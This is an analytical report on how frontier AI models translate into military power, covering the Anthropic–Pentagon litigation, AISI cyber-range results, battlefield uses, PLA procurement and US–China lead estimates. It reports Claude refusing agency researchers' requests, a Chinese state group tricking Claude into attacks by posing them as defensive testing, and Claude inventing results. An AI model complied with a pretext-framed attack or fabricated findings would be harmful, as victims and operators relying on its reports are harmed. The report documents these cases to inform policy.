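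Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. In combat, troops might not have time to wait for an answer.

The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse requests. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and, according to the government, Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms.

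Testing can't fully remove this concern. Government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that models are too large and opaque to inspect the way the military inspects hardware. Each new version could contain restrictions that the tests miss, so the Pentagon has to trust the developer, and it said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. A supplier can narrow a military's choices by refusing requests, updating its model or threatening to withdraw, even if it means no harm. Wei and Shu propose that armed forces make models easy to replace and keep control of the rules, records and final approval. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this design, but the design would reduce dependence on a difficult supplier without requiring the government to punish it.

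### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation and its prohibitions covered only two uses. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it pointed to the gaps in existing law that Amodei described in his 2026 essay, and added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

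This resembles a manufacturer's refusal to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the military could reject the limits without losing access to AI.

The evidence that Anthropic might interfere with operations is weak. The agency that reported refusals was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the court record shows no attempt to stop Claude from being used. Michael had also warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim.

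The argument from democratic control gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic did not contest the Pentagon's right to do so. The argument doesn't justify Hegseth's order that defence contractors give up Claude in work unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for the order.

### Why the two courts differed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media, before Judge Lin in California.

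Lin suspended those measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges concluded that the harm of judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict outweighed a limited financial risk to one company.

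The final rulings turned on two similar definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
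| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin concluded that section 3252 targets covert attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered less intrusive measures. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

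In an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, within the meaning of FASCSA, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 uses narrower language.

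The majority agreed with the Pentagon that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court also accepted that a complete break with Anthropic was reasonable, because reviewing every system that used Claude would have been slow and expensive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that she would limit "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a broader reading, she reasoned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction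 it dislikes.

This danger extends to other AI developers and to companies outside AI. Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests, and many software companies can change their products through updates. National Law Review points out that a company might count as a supply-chain risk just because it can cut off service for non-payment. If the ruling stands, the government will have a strong threat to use in negotiations with many of its technology suppliers.

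### The disagreement about free speech

The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which the different wording of the two laws does not explain. Both accepted that Anthropic's public statements about AI safety were protected speech. Lin found that those statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk increased because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

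These causes are difficult to separate because Anthropic refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and made it depend on the contract, which supports the majority, although the press had by then been covering the dispute for weeks. The language of his order favours Lin's account, as does its breadth, since a disagreement over military use gave him no obvious reason to restrict contractors' civilian business.

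The party of the president who appointed each judge doesn't explain the whole split. Joe Biden, a Democrat, appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections and that the court ignored clear evidence of retaliation.

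Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition a week later. They included former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines and former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The officials argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before his department had produced the reasons for it. They also warned that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of useful technology during its competition with China and discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Several of the signatories served in Democratic administrations, but the group includes officials from both parties.

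In November a Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief opposing a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed pro-executive rulings. The court had not announced a decision by then.

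For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises contractors to find out where they use Anthropic's products, because it is unclear whether the restriction covers administrative software that only indirectly supports a contract.

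### What refusal cost

Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the Pentagon, sued the government, and obtained a court order against it 17 days later. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs in its support, as did 149 former judges. Anthropic continued to release models and was soon discussing one of them, Mythos, with the White House. No Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused a military demand, and one that did would have no independent court to protect it. Alibaba's treatment after its founder merely criticised regulators suggests the penalty for refusing could be severe.

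Anthropic's refusal was still expensive. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and began to remove Claude. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. The company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures took effect, but it made that estimate as a litigant, and Lin's order prevented much of the damage. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer with fewer private customers might not have been able to afford to refuse.

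The refusal also did little to limit the Pentagon, because Anthropic could not stop its competitors from supplying the military. The American government can therefore benefit from having developers at home without compelling all of them, as long as at least one capable company accepts its terms.

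## How does a lead in AI models become military power?

A better model adds to a state's military power only once its armed forces can use it in operations, a step known as fielding. How long fielding takes depends on the use. Hackers can start working with a new model within days of receiving it, while a missile designed with the model's help still has to be tested and manufactured. The main routes from a model to military force are cyber operations, intelligence analysis, targeting and planning, autonomous vehicles, and faster weapons research.

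### Cyber operations

An attack on a computer network takes many steps. The attacker finds a weak machine, breaks in, steals passwords, and moves to other machines until they reach the data or controls they want. Older software automates single steps, such as scanning for known flaws, and leaves a human expert to decide what to do next. The newest AI models can make those decisions themselves and find flaws that nobody knew about.

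The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the best measurements of this ability. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model usually gets ten attempts and can process up to 100 million tokens, or short pieces of text, in each. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI (2026) reports the results of tests that AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, ran in July on Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model.

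| Model | Home state | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | United States | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | United States | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | China | 1 | 17 |

By July the strongest American models finished six or seven attempts out of ten and reached step 28.5 on average. But ten attempts are a small sample, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. AISI earlier recorded two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and by that measure Kimi K3 was close to Opus 4.6, an American model about five months older.

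The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had done this before. Industrial control systems run power stations and waterworks, which makes them more obvious wartime targets than an office network.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long they take an expert. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two newest American models have since exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a country with a five-month lead would have models that could complete cyber tasks roughly twice as long as its rival's models could. But the estimate comes from a narrow set of exercises, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more.

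All these results overstate what the models could do to a well-defended opponent. AISI's test networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that this newer and stronger OpenAI model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Armed forces try to harden their most important systems, so a high score on a test range may overstate the military power a model provides.

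Hackers working for a state have already used a frontier model in real attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Claude by presenting the attacks as defensive testing, and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check Claude's work by hand because it sometimes invented results. These details come mainly from Anthropic. If they are accurate, the Chinese state benefited from an American model despite having no authority over its developer. Anthropic could not have detected the campaign if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

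### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, gained early access to Mythos. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an anonymous official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified flaws in highly secure systems within hours during a test, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Finding a flaw is a much smaller achievement than breaking in, because the flaw may be difficult to reach or useless on its own.

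The *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was also using Mythos for offensive operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to advise on the model and adapt it to particular uses. One person close to the arrangement said it would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

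The NSA was doing this while the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic as a security risk, which suggests that the agency considered the model hard to replace. But parts of the agency lost access to the successor model in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By August, a senior official was saying that the NSA wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

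More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records a similar objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. These objections cast doubt on Anthropic's special position more than on the American lead, since OpenAI is also American.

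Such a model probably gives an army an advantage in a long contest rather than the means to land a single crippling strike. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts a persistent, low-level contest over the networks, logistics and infrastructure that support American forces. A state that finds flaws faster can repair its own systems and keep more ways into its opponent's, but it has to keep finding new flaws because the opponent will fix the old ones.

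### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more messages, recordings and images than their analysts can examine. For years they have used narrow AI systems that can each do only one task, such as translating speech or finding vehicles in satellite images, and must be trained on examples of that task. A frontier model can read an intercepted message, compare it with an image and a shipping record, and answer an analyst's questions about all three. It can also write programs to search new kinds of data.

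The advantage of a newer model is much harder to measure in intelligence analysis than in cyber operations. AISI can see right away whether a model has taken over its test network, but analysts may not learn for months, or ever, that an intelligence assessment was wrong. Analysts also lose some of the time a model saves them if it invents results, as Claude did for the Chinese hackers, because they have to check its claims against the sources.

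Better operational data may matter more than a model that is a few months newer. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that once models are "good enough" the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. For example, an agency that intercepts an enemy's orders and analyses them with last year's model will usually learn more than one that has the newest model but no intercepts.

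### Targeting and planning in Venezuela and Iran

Before striking a target, a military staff has to locate it, confirm what it is, choose a weapon and get approval. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video using narrow image-recognition AI. The later Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines images, sensor data and reports on one screen. A frontier model also lets officers search all this material in ordinary language, and it can rank possible targets and draft several plans for them to compare.

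American forces used Claude in two military campaigns in early 2026, according to press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that they used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude contributed. The newspaper also reported that the US command for the Middle East used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles in the strikes on Iran. Those strikes began on 28 February, a day after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

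The *Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

These reports show that militaries have used frontier models in combat operations, but not that the models changed the result. The United States had far stronger air forces than Venezuela or Iran and would very probably have won with older software. No public account compares the speed or accuracy of the planning with and without Claude. Producing target lists faster can also do harm if officers approve them without enough time to notice mistakes.

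### Autonomous vehicles

A drone needs to recognise what its camera sees and steer within a fraction of a second, often on a small battery-powered chip. Small models trained for these tasks do them better than a frontier model, which needs a data centre and takes longer to respond. An enemy will also try to jam the radio link that a drone would need to reach a frontier model.

The Cipher Brief points out that the Pentagon cannot build OpenAI's cloud-only models into weapons, sensors or field equipment. The US Army announced a programme in March 2026 to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the programme is at an early stage. Ukraine has much more combat experience with AI in drones, although no frontier developer is based there.

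A frontier model can still help indirectly. Engineers can use it to write and test a drone's control software, or to train a smaller model that fits on board. A commander with a reliable connection could also tell a model in plain language to search a valley, and have it divide the work among 50 drones. This last ability is new, and narrow systems mostly lack it. How much an army gains depends on whether it has the drones and can keep the connection during a battle.

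### Faster weapons research

Scientists already use narrow AI systems for tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein. A frontier model can take on more of the research process by reading the literature, suggesting a design, writing the simulation that tests it and revising the design after a failure. Anthropic expects this to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, and so turn a lead in AI into a growing lead across military technology.

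Using AI to speed up weapons research could matter most in the long run, but this route has the least public evidence. There is no equivalent of AISI's range for weapons research, and faster research may save less time than expected. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, three for research and design and seven for testing, approval and building the production line. If AI makes research and design ten times faster, that part takes about four months, but the whole programme still takes 7.3 years. To save much more time, the state also has to speed up its test ranges and factories.

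Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would run robots that build factories. So the century of military progress he expects within a decade depends on automating physical work as well as thinking. Current models are much closer to automating the thinking, especially where a computer can check the result.

### What the Chinese army is buying

Most of the public evidence on the PLA comes from procurement documents. A tender, or request for proposals, describes something the PLA wants to buy, and an award notice shows that it has chosen a supplier. Neither proves that the supplier delivered a working product or that soldiers use it.

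*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wanted AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. Another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutions that have long worked with the PLA won the most. The data in both studies end just before DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, so they show broad demand for AI more than demand for frontier models.

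Later documents mention those models by name. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months requesting tools built on DeepSeek's models, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. These counts are only a rough guide to the PLA's interest, because it is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive purchases.

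There is much less evidence of deployment. The state-owned arms maker Norinco has presented the P60, a self-driving military vehicle that uses DeepSeek. OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war* quotes Reuters as saying that the extent to which China has deployed such systems is a state secret. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. In the same investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters said it could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

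Some advocates blur this distinction. Anthropic writes that the PLA is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles". *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a request that CSET researchers found for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The request supports the claim that the PLA wants to use DeepSeek for drone swarms, not that it already does.

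### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The country with the best AI model may not gain the most military power from it if armies differ greatly in how well they use new technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out adoption-capacity theory, which explains who benefits from a military innovation by how much money it takes and how far an armed force must change its organisation to use it. Rich states can afford an innovation and still fail to make the organisational changes, because new methods threaten the careers and habits of officers who succeeded with the old ones.

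The aircraft carrier is one of his cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But the Royal Navy saw carriers mainly as support for its battleships, and for most of the next two decades the air force controlled the aircraft that flew from them. The Japanese and American navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force, and by 1941 both had overtaken Britain.

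Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to his diffusion theory, a country gains most from general-purpose technologies (those useful in almost every industry, such as electricity) by spreading them widely. To do this, it needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

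Ding's example is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States became the leading economic power even though Germany dominated the new chemical industry and had outstanding scientists. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools, which let American factories in many industries make interchangeable parts, and to American colleges, which trained many mechanical engineers to use these tools. By analogy, the country that puts adequate models into thousands of factories, laboratories and military units could overtake the one that builds the best model.

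Both theories weaken the claim that the leading developer's home state will automatically become stronger, but neither implies that China will win. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than its research output suggests. The Cipher Brief argues the opposite, that China can put its technology companies to work for its armed forces immediately. But CSET's contract data show that the PLA's established suppliers still win the most AI work, which fits that view poorly.

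The historical cases may also be a poor guide to software. A navy needed years to build a carrier and train its crew, but an agency that already uses one model can sometimes switch to a better one by changing a setting. Ding's theory describes growth over decades, so it is of little use for assessing a cyber operation next month.

### How much of the lead reaches the field

Suppose that country A's developers have a lead of L months over country B's. Each country's armed forces then need time to turn the model into a capability they can use, which takes D(A) months in country A and D(B) months in country B. Country A fields the capability in month D(A), and country B fields it in month L + D(B). The difference is A's lead in the field:

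L + D(B) − D(A)

Suppose A's developers reach a capability 5 months before B's, but A's army takes 24 months to field it and B's army takes 18. Counting from when A's developers reach the capability, A fields it in month 24 and B in month 23 (5 + 18), so B's army is a month ahead even though B's developers are slower.

The Cipher Brief describes an American lead of a few months as effectively meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't quite follow, because under the formula A would keep its full lead of 5 months if both armies took 24 months. Slow adoption removes the lead only when A is slower than B, but long delays make that more likely. A 24-month programme that overruns by 25% finishes six months late, which is more than the whole lead. With the same percentage overrun, a one-month programme finishes about a week late.

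Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that a regime could field a new capability in "weeks, not years". If A is 5 months ahead of B in models, and A needs one month to field a model while B needs two, A's lead in the field is 6 months. On this view, developers largely determine which army is ahead, while Horowitz and Ding think the armed forces and the wider economy do.

In cyber operations, a lead in AI models could plausibly become military power within weeks, because neither side has to manufacture anything. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and nine weeks later Warner was describing tests on classified systems. Military staff are also learning to use such models. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in an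 exercise that November. A real attack is harder than an exercise, and agencies may need months to gain access to the target.

Intelligence analysis and planning fall in between. The initial work is slow. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret clearance, and Estes says many military AI projects stall between prototype and trusted use because they lack clean data or clear authority. Once a system such as Maven is running, a newer model can go into it much faster. But even a change of supplier can take longer than the lead Anthropic estimates, since Trump's order allowed up to six months to replace Claude.

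The theories of Horowitz and Ding are more convincing for vehicles and new weapons. An army has to buy the machines, train people to operate and repair them, and work out new tactics. A better model speeds up only part of this. A software update to drones already in service could be an exception, since it might arrive within weeks.

The formula also treats fielding as a single date, but in a long war the quantity of weapons matters at least as much as that date. If a planning system finds 1,000 targets a day but the air force has only 200 missiles a day to fire, a model that finds 2,000 will not increase the number of strikes, though it may help officers choose the best 200. Ukraine's government said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the war there has used up shells and missiles faster than many factories could replace them. China makes most of the world's small commercial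 drones and has far more shipbuilding capacity than the United States. In a long war over Taiwan, American forces with better models could still run out of missiles and ships before China does.

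## How long can one country keep its lead?

American developers have led Chinese ones for about three years without widening their lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models followed seven months later on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The United States has far more chips and money, but Chinese developers offset part of this advantage by obtaining American chips and learning from American models.

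### Estimates of the lead

To measure a lead, researchers give American and Chinese models the same tests, combine the results into one score, and then find when an American model first reached the score of today's best Chinese model. Epoch's index draws on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields to evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, quotes the technical paper in which DeepSeek made its own estimate. The most recent figure, from late November, is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

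| Source | Models behind the American frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
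| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a well-known mathematics contest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. The gap was wider on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, where V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it would perform on an army's own problems.

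The measured lead also depends on the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old American model on short cyber tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched only a model almost seven months old. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

The choice of statistical rule can also change the measured gap by months. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model unless the older one is significantly better. This gives a gap of four months, which grows to six if the open-weight model must score higher. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 points out that new models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones. The gap depends on which of the two it is compared with,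 and scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines to both countries' models.

Some reports measure the lead by model scores instead of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the March scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. The scores work like chess ratings, which have an arbitrary zero, so the percentage means very little. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small gap, but ordinary users' questions rarely test the limits of either model.

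### The case of Kimi K3

Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, differ widely. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes it as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. For the article, seven models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Kimi K3 produced a fully working site for $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But most of the seven models produced a fully working site, so the test can't show which of those is more capable.

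The joint assessment by CAISI and AISI used harder tasks. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any. Kimi K3's overall score, which gives credit for partial progress, was 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models on the simulated company network described earlier.

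The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have obtained the same results, though an intelligence agency with a special agreement might. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and TechInformed's *Open-Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. The agencies call the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

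Both assessments can be right, because Kimi K3 may be nearly as useful to a business as the best American model but much less useful to a military hacker. The harder tests matter more for the balance of military power.

### Is the gap growing?

The evidence does not show a clear trend. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and by its tests open-weight models had narrowed that gap by mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the gap for open-weight models, however, rose slightly, from three months to four.

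In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of general ability, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of this gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. The nine-month estimate also assumes that limits on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers further. Tom's Hardware cites a firmer comparison by Epoch, which puts Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

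Published models may not be the best ones. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figure may understate the gap. The size of the error depends on how long each side waits:

true lead = published gap + American delay − Chinese delay

Outsiders don't know how long American or Chinese developers wait to release a finished model. If the Americans wait four months and the Chinese wait one, a six-month gap between public releases means a true lead of nine months. But if a Chinese developer secretly supplied the PLA with a model and delayed its public release for longer than the Americans did, the true lead would be shorter than the gap between releases.

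### What keeps the United States ahead

The main American advantage is in chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. Rubin also moves data in and out of memory about five times as fast.

China's chipmakers struggle to close this gap because they lack the best tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines that need several passes to print similar patterns, which raises costs and spoils more chips. They also cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

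Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study that Chris McGuire published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire, who worked on technology controls in the Biden administration and argues for keeping them, combined the companies' product plans with estimates of how many chips each could make. His forecast is uncertain because Huawei's production is not public. It also compares two companies rather than two countries, so it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, American chips in Chinese hands, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

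Anthropic also cites a forecast, attributed only to "one study", that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter American controls. That falls between the sevenfold advantage that Epoch's shares imply and the 16-fold advantage that 80,000 Hours gives.

American companies can also spend more than Chinese ones. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. China has cheaper and more plentiful electricity, but it cannot fully use this advantage without more chips.

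### How American chips reach Chinese developers

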